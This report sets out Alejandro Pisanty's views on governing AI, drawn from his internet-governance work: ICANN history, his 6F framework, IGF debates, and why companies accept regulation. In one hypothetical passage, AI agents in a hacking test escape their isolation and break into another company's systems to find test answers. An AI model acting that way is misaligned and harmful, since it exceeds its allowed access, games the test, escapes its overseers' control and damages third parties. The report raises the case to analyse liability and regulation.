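# Alejandro Pisanty on AI governance and the lessons of internet governance

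## Who is Alejandro Pisanty, and what is his experience of internet governance?

Alejandro Pisanty Baruch is a Mexican theoretical chemist, a professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), and a veteran of internet governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions that coordinate the internet and handle its problems. He sat for nearly eight years on the board of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's names, and for almost two decades he led the Mexican chapter of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes technical standards and wider access. Since at least 2023, he has also spoken publicly about how to govern artificial intelligence. He argues that governments should address AI's problems one at a time, applying existing rules where they fit, and that companies will share in governing AI only if they have a reason to. He bases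 both arguments on his work on the internet.

### From chemistry to computing

According to a CV that Pisanty supplied to ICANN, he earned his doctorate in theoretical chemistry at UNAM in 1984 and then spent two years at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart. UNAM credits him with 50 years of service in its *Reporte individual* (2025), which lists papers on the electronic structure of metals and graphite as well as books on the internet. He was still teaching spectroscopy in 2024, along with a course called Science and Society. A 1995 paper of his relates the structure of chemical compounds to how strongly they block an enzyme. This background is relevant to his views on AI governance because he uses molecular modelling as his example when he warns that rules written with chatbots in mind could hamper other uses of AI.

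Pisanty came to internet governance through university computing. He was UNAM's director general for academic computing services from 1997 to 2000 and again from 2002 to 2008, and in between he ran open and distance education. The computing unit had more than 1,200 staff and an annual budget of about 30 million dollars, and it served a university of 300,000 students. It ran the university's network and supercomputers, and it housed a computer security team that worked with banks and the police. His experience operating a large part of the internet places him in what people in the field call the technical community, the engineers, operators and researchers who build and run the internet.

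### The domain name system and ICANN

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) lets people use names such as unam.mx instead. The root, at the top of the DNS hierarchy, lists who runs each ending, such as .mx or .com. The operator of .mx keeps the list of names under .mx, and UNAM decides what goes under unam.mx. To find an address, a computer queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for .mx. Those direct it to UNAM's servers, which supply the address. Because each level delegates to the next, nobody has to maintain a single directory of every name.

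The root, however, has to be the same for everyone. If two organisations published rival roots, one name could lead to two different places. In his November 2021 slides, *Principles and effects of the Internet*, Pisanty called the root a potential Achilles heel of the system. Engineers respond by keeping many copies of the root and using "anycast", which lets machines in different places share one address and sends traffic to a nearby machine.

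Since 1998, ICANN has coordinated this system, the allocation of addresses and some other technical parameters. It works largely through contracts with the companies that run and sell names, not under a treaty. It is the best-known case of multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts share the decisions. Groups of interested parties draft policy, and a board considers it. According to ICANN's *Board Members*, the board has four non-voting liaisons and 16 voting members from sectors such as business, academia and civil society.

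Pisanty joined that board almost at the start. On 28 October 1999 ICANN announced nine new directors, three from each of its supporting organisations, according to a notice from one of them, the Address Supporting Organization (ASO). The organisation for domain names chose Pisanty, and the one for protocols chose Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and would debate AI with Pisanty a quarter of a century later. Pisanty served until June 2007, according to the list of former directors kept by the GNSO, ICANN's present body for generic domain names. He was vice-chair from 2002 to 2006. By his own account, from 2000 to 2003 he also chaired the committee that restructured the whole organisation, which required negotiating with all its constituent groups. From 2010 to 2012 he led a team of 17 experts that reviewed ICANN's work on the security and stability of the DNS.

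His posts at the Internet Society overlap with these. He chaired its Mexican chapter from 1998 to 2017, according to a Spanish biography on ICANN's site and *Alejandro Pisanty* from the Internet Hall of Fame, which inducted him in 2021. The Internet Society's *Past and Current Members of the Board of Trustees* lists him as a trustee elected by the chapters, serving from 2007 to 2011. In Mexico he helped lead #InternetNecesario, a campaign that stopped a tax on internet access.

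### The United Nations and the Internet Governance Forum

Some governments were unhappy with ICANN's approach and wanted more control for themselves at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations process that ran from 2001 to 2005 by Pisanty's dating. In 2004 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance, and Pisanty was a member. The Internet Society's *Alejandro Pisanty*, a biography from that period, credits him with successfully defending a "multiple-stakeholder, problem-oriented, consensus-based model" there against a strong push by officials and intergovernmental bodies. The Society had taken a side in the dispute, so its judgement that he succeeded is partisan, but the phrase fairly describes the view he still holds.

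The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and activists discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. Pisanty joined its advisory group, which plans the programme, in 2005. The forum has since grown. Its 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, drew more than 8,000 participants from 160 countries, and the UN has now given the forum a permanent mandate, according to the Dynamic Coalition on Core Internet Values' *Activity Report 2025*. Standing groups called "dynamic coalitions", which anyone may join, do much of the work between meetings. There were 32 of them in early 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026), a bulletin from DENIC, the registry for German domain names.

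### Core internet values

Pisanty belongs to the coalition on core internet values, which grew out of a workshop at the 2009 Internet Governance Forum in Egypt. Its members try to identify the properties that make the internet what it is. Olivier Crépin-Leblond, the chair, described them in a session at the 2024 forum, transcribed as *From Internet Openness to AI Openness* (Internet Governance Forum, 2024). The internet is a single global resource, open to all. It is interoperable, so any two machines on it can exchange data, whoever made them. It is decentralised, with no overall control apart from the single naming system.

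The internet is also end-to-end, meaning that the network only carries data and the devices at either end provide the features. A newcomer can therefore launch an application without asking network operators to rebuild anything. Crépin-Leblond derived another value from this, that the internet is user-centric, since people choose which services to use. The network is also robust and reliable, having grown from a few thousand users to billions without collapsing. The coalition later added safety to cover measures that protect the network from failure and its users from malware.

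At the same session Pisanty offered a test for such values: if you take one away, you no longer have the internet. Without interoperability, for instance, you would have a single vendor's network. By that test, safety looks more like a goal than a defining property, since the internet has plenty of malware and is still recognisably the internet.

Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change, who also spoke in Riyadh, made a sharper challenge. She pointed out that "open internet" has no agreed definition, and that a handful of platforms have turned much of what people see online into competing walled gardens. Crépin-Leblond had already conceded some erosion but maintained that the basic values still held. Both can be right, because he was describing the network and she was describing the services that run on it. An open network evidently does not guarantee open services, and the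 coalition itself now lists the concentration of power in a few companies among its worries.

### Different problems, different institutions

Pisanty has long separated the network from what people do with it. In *WSIS Consultation*, a statement for a UN review that he posted on his blog in July 2015, he argued that a "layered analysis" helps to tell technical problems from social ones. Replying to another participant who had raised online hatred and incitement to violence, he said that these begin in society at large, and that people should work out which layer a problem starts in before deciding which layer to act in. He has since turned the idea into the 6F framework, a list of six factors by which the internet changes older conduct.

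If problems differ in this way, it makes little sense to hand them all to one authority, so Pisanty's model of internet governance is distributed. Each problem gets the institution that suits it, with the participants who can do something about it, and some of these institutions can be temporary. One example in the 2015 statement is the response to that year's earthquake in Nepal. Within hours, members of the Internet Society's Nepal chapter were working to restore electricity and communications. Volunteers abroad set up an online crisis room with them, internet providers, staff of the state regulator and relief groups. The task force dissolved once it was no longer useful. Pisanty praised the internet's "plasticity of creating but also shutting down response capabilities".

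Domain names and phishing show the same principle in more permanent form. The DNS needs a coordinator because two people cannot both hold unam.mx. It therefore has a single coordinating body with a defined membership, contracts and a budget, which companies accepted partly because they feared stronger rules from the US government. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords, has no equivalent of the DNS root for a single body to coordinate. Pisanty's 2021 slides describe it as fraud by impersonation, committed at enormous scale by people who hide behind anonymity and move between jurisdictions. It helps when people who see different parts of the crime share information quickly. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an international coalition of companies, law-enforcement agencies and researchers, collects and shares reports of attacks.

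Pisanty has done this second kind of work too. From 2004 to 2008, he took part in a Mexican "e-Crime" group and ran its secretariat. Banks and other financial firms met regularly with the police, engineers and academics to coordinate their response to phishing. He was also on ICANN's board for most of that time, so he was helping to run two arrangements with quite different members and tools. I think this experience explains more about his later views than any theory does.

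The border between the two is less clear than the contrast suggests. Phishers often register deceptive domain names, and Pisanty's slides list spoofing, the hijacking of names and other "DNS abuse" among ICANN's challenges. Somebody still has to decide who is responsible for each problem, and a distributed system has no obvious place to make that decision.

Pisanty wants engineers in any governance institution. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, he cited an ICANN paper as describing the technical community as a "pillar" of internet governance, more than one participant among many, because it knows what the technology can and cannot do (*Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). Ten years earlier he had called it a neutral platform on which everyone else could coordinate. That is a flattering description from a member of the community, and many engineers, including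 Cerf, a vice-president of Google, work for companies with a stake in the outcome.

Pisanty has written about these institutions for years. His CV lists a 2009 conference paper with Pablo Hinojosa, "Internet Governance Models put to a Test", and a 2015 piece, "The vexing problem of oversight". He also helped draft an ICANN panel's report on the organisation's place among the other bodies that govern the internet.

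### His record on AI

Pisanty's available statements on AI are far fewer than those on internet governance, and most were spoken. The earliest dates from 29 August 2023, when UNAM's Center for Complexity Sciences and the Mexican Academy of Sciences held a public panel after a lecture on ChatGPT. Rueda (2023), in *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario*, reported his contribution in two paragraphs. Pisanty recommended agreements on specific problems, application by application, and was already drawing on the experience of internet governance.

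Pisanty then spoke at two IGF sessions that the core values coalition ran jointly with its sister coalition on network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. At the Riyadh session on 17 December 2024, he spoke by video link as one of eight panellists with about five minutes each. He was not on the panel at the Lillestrøm session on 25 June 2025, but he and Cerf, both online, had been arguing in the chat, and Crépin-Leblond gave each of them the floor. Pisanty's two statements total roughly 1,600 words.

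His remarks survive as live captions, which contain errors, as the forum warns they may. In the Riyadh captions, ICANN appears to date from "five years ago", and a gap in the Lillestrøm text interrupts his comparison between domain names and scams. His general meaning is clear enough, but the exact wording is not very reliable.

The mailing list of the core values coalition is a better source because Pisanty wrote the words himself. On 3 March 2026, Crépin-Leblond (2026), in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, shared an article by Charles Mok, an analyst of AI governance and a trustee of the Internet Society. Mok observed that people in internet governance like to apply their experience to AI, while many people in AI have never heard of ICANN. Pisanty replied within about half an hour with five points and sent two more messages by 7 March. Cerf and three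 other members also joined the exchange. Pisanty's three messages total fewer than 700 words, but they include his fullest account of how powerful companies come to accept regulation.

His blog is no help here because its front page stops at the July 2015 statement. None of the books in UNAM's record, which run to 2023, has AI in the title. In the first of the March messages, he said he was drafting a response to Mok, called AI "THE hot-button issue" for that year's forum, and urged the coalition to start preparing its sessions at once.

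## What does he think should be governed when people speak of governing AI?

Pisanty wants regulators to begin with one use of AI and one problem. The term "AI" covers many technologies with many uses, and he does not think anyone can sensibly govern them as a whole. In remarks in Lillestrøm in June 2025, which appear in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), he said a regulator should first decide which branch of AI it means, then work out what AI adds to an existing problem, see which rules already apply, and say what it wants governance to achieve.

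### Which AI?

At the Riyadh session in December 2024, Pisanty objected to most people's idea of AI as systems that take a written request and return text, images, audio or video (transcript in Digital Watch's *DC-CIV & DC-NN*, 2024). AI also models molecules and forecasts the weather, he said, and people use it for basically three purposes: to find patterns in information that looks chaotic, to find exceptions in information that looks regular, and to extrapolate from either.

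A card-fraud detector learns a customer's normal spending and flags payments that do not fit. A chatbot extrapolates by continuing a text in whatever way its training makes likely. Pisanty attributed chatbots' false statements to this extrapolation. A model can estimate fairly safely between points for which it has data, but beyond them it has nothing to check the estimate against.

The consequences of mistakes also differ between AI systems. A fraud detector's mistake holds up a purchase until the customer calls the bank. If a model proposes a molecule that does not work, chemists find out when they test it. A chatbot's error goes straight to a reader who may never check it. A law that made every AI system explain its output in plain language might help that reader, but it would burden the chemists for little benefit. In Lillestrøm, Pisanty warned against rules so general that those meant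 for one use "will impede progress in other ones". In Riyadh, he gave the example of a country that tries to stop chatbots from spreading misinformation and thereby loses its chance to join "the molecular modeling revolution for pharmaceutics".

Others supported him on this point. Vint Cerf told the Riyadh session that Google had recently predicted the weather better with machine learning than with the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move. William Drake, a veteran of the early disputes over internet governance, said in Lillestrøm that AI's uses range from medicine to the environment, so nobody can assume that a given internet principle applies to all of them. He suggested drawing up a matrix of which principles apply to which uses.

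General-purpose models make the sorting harder than Pisanty's examples suggest. The same chatbot can help a chemist, advise a patient and write a fraudster's emails. Sorting AI by use instead of by technique solves much of this, since a health regulator can handle the patient's case and the police can handle the fraudster's. But it doesn't settle who is responsible for the model before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

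### Conduct and technology

Once a regulator has picked a use, Pisanty wants it to separate what people are trying to do from what the technology changes. He said in Riyadh that cybercrime did not begin with the internet, because people who wanted to take your money or hurt you used to do it by fax, by post or face to face. He sees misinformation as an old problem too, dating it to "at least the Babylonians". He accepted that AI makes it easy to spread subtle misinformation on a large scale, but he wanted governments to look at who creates it and why, and to teach people not to fall for it, before they regulate the tool. In its account of 2025, the Dynamic Coalition on Core Internet Values also cautioned against over-regulating AI technology itself.

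He makes this separation with the 6F framework, which he explained in a May 2020 article about the pandemic for MediaNama, an Indian site on technology policy. In the article, he thanked Cerf for discussions that helped to develop it. You can start with something people do online and imagine it without the internet, to see what older conduct underlies it. Or you can start with the older conduct and ask how each of six factors would change it online.

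Scaling is the growth of an activity from isolated cases to millions, increased by network effects. When the pandemic sent people home, for instance, work, school and shopping moved online at once, and the core of the network held up well.

Identity matters because the internet does not check who anyone is, leaving that to the services and organisations at its edges. This protects people who need to be anonymous but also makes impersonation easy. Pisanty did not expect better identification to solve misinformation, since people would remain gullible and well-identified sources have always spread lies in print and on the air.

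The third factor is jurisdiction. Online activity crosses borders that laws and police forces do not. During the pandemic, this helped laboratories share what they knew, but it also helped fraudsters.

A barrier, such as the cost of entering an industry, keeps people from taking up an activity at all, while friction is the effort each action takes once they have started. The internet has lowered both, so strangers in several countries can now form a team, and a reader can forward a false story with one click. Pisanty noted that social networks had begun to put friction back with notices that pointed to trustworthy sources and gave users a moment to think. He added that this had "certainly" not stopped disinformation.

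Memory is the internet's ability to keep records, and to lose them when somebody deletes a file or its format becomes obsolete. Pisanty expected the record of the pandemic to be useful for decades, but he also worried about the privacy of people whose movements contact-tracing apps had logged.

In his 2021 slides, Pisanty applied the six factors to a "nice" example, Wikipedia, and a "naughty" one, phishing. The underlying conduct on Wikipedia is people working together on an encyclopaedia. The site favoured anonymous contributors at first, then introduced more identification because of infighting and trolling. In phishing, scale takes a fraudster from about 50 attempts a day to "zillions" a minute, and the scheme depends on victims who click instantly. Memory helps the fraudster, who can use old data to prepare, but it also helps investigators, who can use the record of his mistakes to catch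 him.

Pisanty returned to friction in 2026. On 22 June, in *Another dimesion of Internet Values*, Sivasubramanian Muthusamy asked the coalition's mailing list what had changed since the internet's early years. Another member, Joly MacFie, replied with an account of a talk by the researcher danah boyd, who had criticised discussions of AI for treating all friction as waste. Pisanty answered that "it often is friction that it's easier to act upon". Restoring some friction does not solve phishing "structurally", he wrote, but it gives people, banks and retailers a way to act against it.

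### An illustration: the voice-cloning scam

The framework describes the internet, so a scam that also relies on AI is a useful test of it. In this report's own example, which is not Pisanty's, a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her son and says he has had an accident and needs money at once. The caller is a fraudster who has fed a recording of the son to a program that imitates voices. Without the AI and the internet, this would still be fraud by impersonation, which people have long committed by letter and telephone.

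| Factor | What changes | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | One person can make a few dozen calls a day; software can make thousands, in many voices. | Phone companies block numbers that call in bulk. |
| Identity | A familiar voice no longer proves who is calling. | Families agree on a password, or call back on a number they know. |
| Jurisdiction | The caller, the victim and the bank account may be in three countries. | Banks and police forces share reports across borders. |
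| Barriers | The caller needs a short recording instead of a talent for mimicry. | Voice-cloning services ask for proof that the speaker has consented. |
| Friction | The victim can send the money within seconds, while she is still frightened. | Banks delay a first payment to a new account. |
| Memory | Online videos supply the voice and the family details, while call and payment records leave a trail. | People post less, and investigators get quick access to the records. |

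Most of these responses need no law on AI. Fraud is already a crime, and a bank can delay a payment without knowing whether the voice on the phone was real. Friction looks like the easiest place to start here too, because a bank can add a delay on its own, whereas catching the caller may require police from three countries. Only the consent check is a rule for an AI product. Separating conduct from technology therefore still allows rules for the technology, and it helps a regulator find the particular feature that needs one.

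### Using the rules that exist

Pisanty expects that most of the rules needed to govern AI already exist. His main example in Lillestrøm was public purchasing, where government standards already rule out systems that discriminate or do harm. "You can apply those rules instead of creating a whole new world", he said. For example, a ministry buying software to rank benefit applications could write the standards into its call for bids, test the bidders' systems and reject any that treat some groups unfairly.

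His other example was medical devices, since regulators already have many rules for automated ones. He granted that AI would bring different and larger harms, with more uncertainty, but said "we know how to deal with that" and that what remained was to change the scale and understand these factors better. This may understate the difficulty, because adapting medical regulation to AI takes more than a change of scale. A regulator can test a conventional infusion pump and expect the next one off the line to behave the same way, but a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developer may replace it a month after approval. Regulators can adapt to this, for instance by checking devices after they go on sale.

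In Riyadh he had added liability, or legal responsibility for harm. Makers of commercial products already bear it, and so do public officials who buy systems that work badly. He compared buying a system that distributes social-security money in a biased way to buying cars without airbags, in which people then die. He also praised the United Kingdom for regulating "by the verticals", or industry by industry. (The captions read "center specific" regulation, almost certainly an error for "sector-specific".) This approach is attractive because a medical regulator already knows how to recognize a dangerous device.

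Drake warned in Lillestrøm that people in UN discussions seemed to be bringing ideas from other fields to AI, which he compared to applying the rules for the telegraph to the telephone and then those for the telephone to television. His warning is strongest against broad principles carried from one technology to the next. Pisanty's examples are less vulnerable to it because the use stays the same, as with a device that diagnoses cancer whether or not it contains AI. But his examples help less with a use that has no regulator yet. Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, described one in Riyadh. Chatbots increasingly give people a single answer, often without clear sources or any way to adjust the settings, where a search engine gave them many links. This can narrow what people read even if nobody is misbehaving.

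Whether that calls for a new rule depends on what a government wants, which Pisanty would ask next. In Lillestrøm he listed some possible aims: more competition, less discrimination and bias, more respect for intellectual property, and better access to global resources for poorer countries. The aim determines what kind of institution to build. A government worried about competition needs an authority that can examine mergers and contracts, while one that wants wider access may do more by paying for shared computers. Pisanty did not rank the aims or say what to do when they conflict, as they may when strict protection of intellectual property makes training data too expensive for small companies.

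### Demons and imaginary risks

Pisanty is sceptical of some of the alarm about AI. In Riyadh he mentioned a French paper he had come across the day before, on the need to "stop demonizing artificial intelligence". By his account, it did not recommend overconfidence, and it called on governments to regulate AI as well as promote it. Later in the same remarks he called for regulation suited to "risks that are present in reality, and not only the imaginary ones". The words "not only" leave some room for precautions against harms that have not happened yet.

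He gave abandoned open-source software as an example of a real risk, but did not say which risks he considers imaginary. When nobody maintains a program, its defects go unrepaired, and other systems may come to depend on it. He said such code had already caused major security failures on the internet. Digital Watch's summary of the session also credits him with a warning that generative AI loses detail, but in the transcript Cerf gives that warning.

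His 2021 slides open with a list of "buzz, hype, and headlines" about the internet, including the claim that it is making us all stupid and lazy. No dated statement by Pisanty on AI hype, AI catastrophe or generative AI in universities has been found, so his views on these topics are unknown.

Wanda Muñoz, a member of a feminist AI research network, spoke after him in Riyadh and disagreed with him about demonising AI. She said that people who point out AI's harms are often accused of demonising it, though they rely on documented evidence. She cited harms to access to jobs, health insurance and social services, which fall most heavily on women, migrants, indigenous people and racialised groups. Because the data already contains past discrimination, she wanted institutions to act against it, not merely avoid adding to it.

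Her objection also bears on the separation of conduct from technology. A company may train a hiring system on its past decisions and reproduce an old bias that nobody there intends, so looking for a culprit's intention explains little. Pisanty's remarks on liability fit this case better than his remarks on intention, because the official who buys the biased benefits system is at fault even if she meant no harm.

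### When no person intended the harm

Yik Chan Chin, a professor in Beijing who works on AI policy at the Internet Governance Forum, made a broader case for caution at the Riyadh session. The internet developed under "permissionless innovation", which lets people launch a service without asking anyone first. The precautionary principle instead requires them to take care before a harm is proven. Chin doubted that the internet's approach suited AI, because AI is complex, unpredictable and somewhat autonomous. If she is right, a regulator cannot simply look for the person behind the machine, because the machine may do things that nobody chose.

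Suppose, for example, that a company tests the hacking skills of several hundred AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intends to keep them cut off from the internet. The agents find a way out and break into another company's computers to look for the answers to the test. Nobody told them to, and nobody at the company running the test wanted it to happen.

Pisanty advises setting the technology aside to look at the underlying conduct, which in this case is a break-in that no person intended. A phisher wants your password and uses the internet to get it, whereas the people here want only to run a test, and the agents attack an outside company during it. The six factors help to describe the attack, since hundreds of agents acting together is an example of scaling, but none of them covers a system that picks its own target.

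Pisanty's method allows a reply, though he has not given it himself and it is reconstructed here from his 2024 remarks on liability. Laws against hacking generally require intent to gain access without permission, but liability for a defective product usually does not depend on the maker's intent. A carmaker that sells a car with bad brakes is liable for a resulting crash even though it did not intend one. By the same reasoning, the developer in the example should pay for the damage because it built the agents, chose the test and was responsible for keeping them isolated. Cerf came close to this in Lillestrøm when he said that providers of high-risk applications should have to show that they had taken widely agreed steps to reduce the risk.

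I think the reply works for this case, mostly because it is clear whose agents they were. The case would be harder if agents from several companies had acted together, or if a stranger had downloaded a model and set it running. Cerf hoped new technical standards for how agents communicate would help show which agent was responsible for what. Chin pointed out that countries had not yet agreed who should be liable for AI, or whether liability should be civil or criminal.

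Liability also comes after the damage, and a court can award money only for harm that money can repair. Pisanty's own comparison with cars suggests a remedy, since the United States requires airbags in new cars by law instead of relying on lawsuits. A rule on how to isolate agents during a dangerous test would be just as specific and would not affect molecular modelling or card-fraud detection. It would also regulate the technology directly, before anyone had misused it.

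## Why would AI companies accept shared governance?

A government that knows which problem it wants to solve still needs the companies involved to cooperate. Pisanty introduced this as his most important point in Lillestrøm in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he asked why, if a government wants rules for chatbots, OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves in some way". They would have to sit down with their users, their clients and perhaps their future competitors, accept a structure that restricted them, and help pay for it. He added that Chinese providers work under completely different rules.

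A company that accepts limits alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If one developer holds back a model for three months of outside testing while its rivals release theirs, it loses customers and the public is hardly any safer. No developer therefore has much reason to go first, even though all of them might prefer a rule that bound everyone.

### The precedent of ICANN

At the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024, Pisanty suggested that it might be necessary "to scare the companies with the fear of harder regulation" so that they would join academics, users and rights organisations. He said this had worked for domain names 25 years earlier. He wanted to learn from how such different groups had come together, not necessarily to create another ICANN. Later, in Lillestrøm, he said that companies at that time had feared the US government would impose strong competition rules,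 and so they "agreed finally to come together" with civil society and the technical community.

The history supports much of this. In the mid-1990s Network Solutions had the exclusive right to register names ending in .com, .net and .org, under an agreement with the US government. In June 1998 the Commerce Department published its plan for a new private body to coordinate names, and competition was one of the plan's stated principles. Network Solutions at first refused to accept the authority of that body, ICANN, but signed an agreement with it in November 1999 after months of government pressure. The company kept the central .com registry but had to let rival firms sell .com names.

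ICANN was partly the means of introducing the competition rules, so the rules were more than a threat that companies escaped by joining. The US government also had control of the internet's key resources to hand over. Charles Mok, in the article that Crépin-Leblond shared in March 2026, attributes ICANN's success to a coincidence of favourable conditions. The internet was just becoming commercial, the government wanted to "spin off" the running of these resources, and the engineers who had built the network had been debating for years how to do it. The new body could also charge for each name, which gave it a steady income.

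No government holds an equivalent asset in AI that it could hand to a new institution with conditions attached. Even for the internet, the arrangement had a drawback. APNIC's *Internet governance in 2023* (2023) describes a lingering perception that one state controlled the internet, because ICANN worked under a contract with the US government. Other countries, which were used to treaties for post and telephones, objected.

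People also dispute how well ICANN shares power. Sophia Bekele, whose company applied to run .africa, says in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that an independent review found ICANN's board had broken its own bylaws, but that her evidence of misconduct never reached a trial. She lists other applicants who won their reviews and gained little. Bekele is a disappointed applicant, but her complaint is serious, because an institution can give seats to companies and civil society and still offer no remedy to the people it wrongs. Mok replied that he had never meant ICANN as a model for AI, although he had called it a "potential model" in a 2024 post. He values the fact that civil society had a place in ICANN from the beginning, which it lacks in AI governance.

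### From denial to capture

Pisanty does not expect companies to become good partners once they have joined. In his first reply to Mok's article, in the thread that Crépin-Leblond started, he turned from the internet to the history of regulating tobacco and the environment. Rich and powerful industries, he wrote, come to the table only at some point in a sequence:

1. The industry denies that there is a problem.
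2. It denies that the problem is important or widespread.
3. It denies responsibility and shifts it to the people who suffer the harm.
4. It begins to fear rules imposed from outside, and accepts "the meekest form of regulation possible" before anyone can impose them.
5. It weakens the regulator.
6. It captures the regulator, which then serves the industry it is supposed to control.

He gave no examples, but the history of tobacco has some. American cigarette makers publicly disputed for decades that smoking caused cancer, and told courts that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them. In 1965 Congress required a mildly worded warning on each packet. The same law protected the companies from stricter rules by preventing the states from requiring a stronger warning.

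Shared governance becomes possible at the fourth step, when the companies are trying to concede as little as possible. Pisanty wrote that this step needs strong incentives. Besides fear, he named a reason for companies to act together, or "circle the wagons", and a reason to pay. He was wary of companies acting together, because those that can organise to accept rules can also organise to resist them, and he said civil society and the technical community "must act decisively" against it.

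Pisanty complained that payment was "totally missed" at NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo that drew up principles for internet governance, and at NETmundial+10, its 2024 follow-up, which issued guidelines for multistakeholder decision-making. An institution that oversees AI would need staff who can test advanced models, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it oversees. It also could not fund itself as ICANN does, through fees on domain name registrations, because nobody has to register an AI model.

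Voluntary contributions would let a company threaten to stop paying whenever it disliked a decision. A compulsory levy would be safer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, charges fees to the banks and other firms it regulates, and they cannot opt out. But only a government can impose a levy, so this funding would depend on government power, as does companies' fear of regulation.

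Not every industry has followed Pisanty's sequence. American aviation companies pressed for federal safety rules in the 1920s because crashes were frightening passengers away. An AI company that sells to hospitals or banks may similarly want rules that reassure its customers. That motive is weaker when AI harms someone who is not a customer, such as the victim of a voice-cloning scam.

### AI has no single root

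Pisanty began his March message by acknowledging a limit to his own analogy, which is that AI has no central point of control or coordination like that of the DNS, "not yet at least!" This matters because much of ICANN's power comes from the DNS root. A company that wants to run a new ending such as .shop needs an entry in the root, and ICANN makes it sign a contract first. The company could set up a rival root, but hardly anyone would reach the names in it. Companies therefore have a reason to stay with ICANN, even if fear first brought them there.

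Luca Belli, who co-chaired the Lillestrøm session of the Internet Governance Forum, contrasted the internet's decentralised design with a "highly centralized AI architecture" that very few companies can supply. He was talking about who owns the technology, and Pisanty about whether the system needs a single coordinator, so their descriptions don't conflict. If five companies owned every good chatbot, a customer could still switch between them without anyone else having to switch, and two chatbots could answer a question differently without breaking anything. The domain name system, however, would break if there were two versions of its root, even if thousands of small organisations shared ownership of the system.

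Mark Datysgeld made this distinction in the comments on Chris McElroy's CircleID article *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, which Mok was answering. He wrote that everyone has to pick the same root, whereas people can copy a published AI model, retrain it and run it where they like. He said an ordinary graphics card could run models already able to do many legal and illegal tasks. Governments can put pressure on the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms and their own suppliers, but he thought this would mostly determine who could operate at scale through official channels.

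Concentrated ownership gives a government fewer companies to persuade and makes competition law relevant again. This leverage is most useful against harms from the large commercial services. It does little about a fraudster who uses a downloaded model and so has no service contract that a company could cancel.

Mok doubts that governments even want a central point. People once aspired to "one world, one Internet", he writes, but nobody sane wants "one world, one AI". Most countries would like more competitors to choose from, and they see having their own AI as a way to protect their languages and cultures. He concludes that anyone who wants companies and governments to share power over AI will have to find a new way to achieve that.

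### Demand, duty and the open internet

William Drake, who spoke before Pisanty in Lillestrøm, doubted that there was much demand for international AI governance. He said governments agreed on telecommunications rules because, without them, radio signals would interfere with one another and national networks could not exchange traffic. They had to cooperate even when they disagreed about how. He could not say which parts of AI "absolutely require" such coordination. He also did not expect American and Chinese companies to join an engineering task force and "hum their support" for voluntary standards, as internet engineers do when they test for consensus.

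Pisanty asks what would make companies join, and Drake goes further by asking what would make governments press them to. But Drake's test may be too strict. Governments adopted tobacco control because people were dying, though it met no technical need like radio's. AI could create demand for governance in the same way, but that demand would probably come after serious harm and vary from country to country.

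Dominique Hazaël-Massieux of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, suggested an incentive other than fear. AI companies train their models on web pages and reach their customers through the web, so they would harm themselves by impoverishing it until there is nothing left to train on. This argument holds for the industry as a whole but is much weaker for a single company, which keeps everything it gains by taking material today while sharing the later damage with all its rivals.

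Companies have a direct interest in some technical standards. Cerf thought the new standards for AI agents might also limit the liability of the companies that adopt them. Roxana Radu, another commentator at the session, observed that AI developers tend to prefer standards they set themselves to ones they negotiate with a wider community.

Andrew Campling, who works on internet standards, told the session that he would start from social media rather than internet governance. A few companies dominate social media, he said, and they take no interest in multistakeholder initiatives "unless they're commercially worthwhile to them". He said they can easily game such a process, and that any agreement will be irrelevant by the time the participants reach it. He proposed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and wide use of the precautionary principle.

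Campling's proposal largely avoids Pisanty's question, since a legal duty binds a company whether or not it agrees. The proposal is also compatible with Pisanty's reasoning, because companies fear stricter regulation only if they believe a government may pass it. A duty of care could be that regulation, and engineers and users could then help work out which steps count as reasonable. The last two stages of the sequence could still follow, since a company can weaken or capture the regulator that enforces a duty of care as it can any other regulator.

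Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, thought the internet could stay open only if its principles extended to AI. She said that chatbots are becoming the usual way to reach online content, so an open network will not be enough if a handful of AI tools determine what people see. She wanted smaller companies to have access to data, computing power and energy, and suggested that the industry might need fair terms between AI services and the people whose content they use.

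She gave a strong reason for the public to want such rules, but not for a company to accept them. Regulators such as ARCEP enforce network neutrality; internet providers did not adopt it out of respect for the internet's values. Drake noted that the United States no longer even permits network neutrality, and many of the companies she wants to open up are American.

### The United Nations and the federated alternative

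Pisanty preferred a "federated approach" to a world body for AI, mainly because he thought it would be easier to achieve. He did not describe it in detail, but it would presumably let existing regulators cooperate while keeping their own powers. In Riyadh he warned against "the delusion of a one world government" and said, "We don't need a UN artificial intelligence agency." He also dismissed the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted three months earlier.

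He draws another reason from the internet's history. In another of his March 2026 messages, he wrote that engineers had built much of internet governance first, "under the radar for many governments", so people could test it and converge by about 2000. Governments are watching AI closely and already disagree about it, so a single global design would have to survive their disputes from the start.

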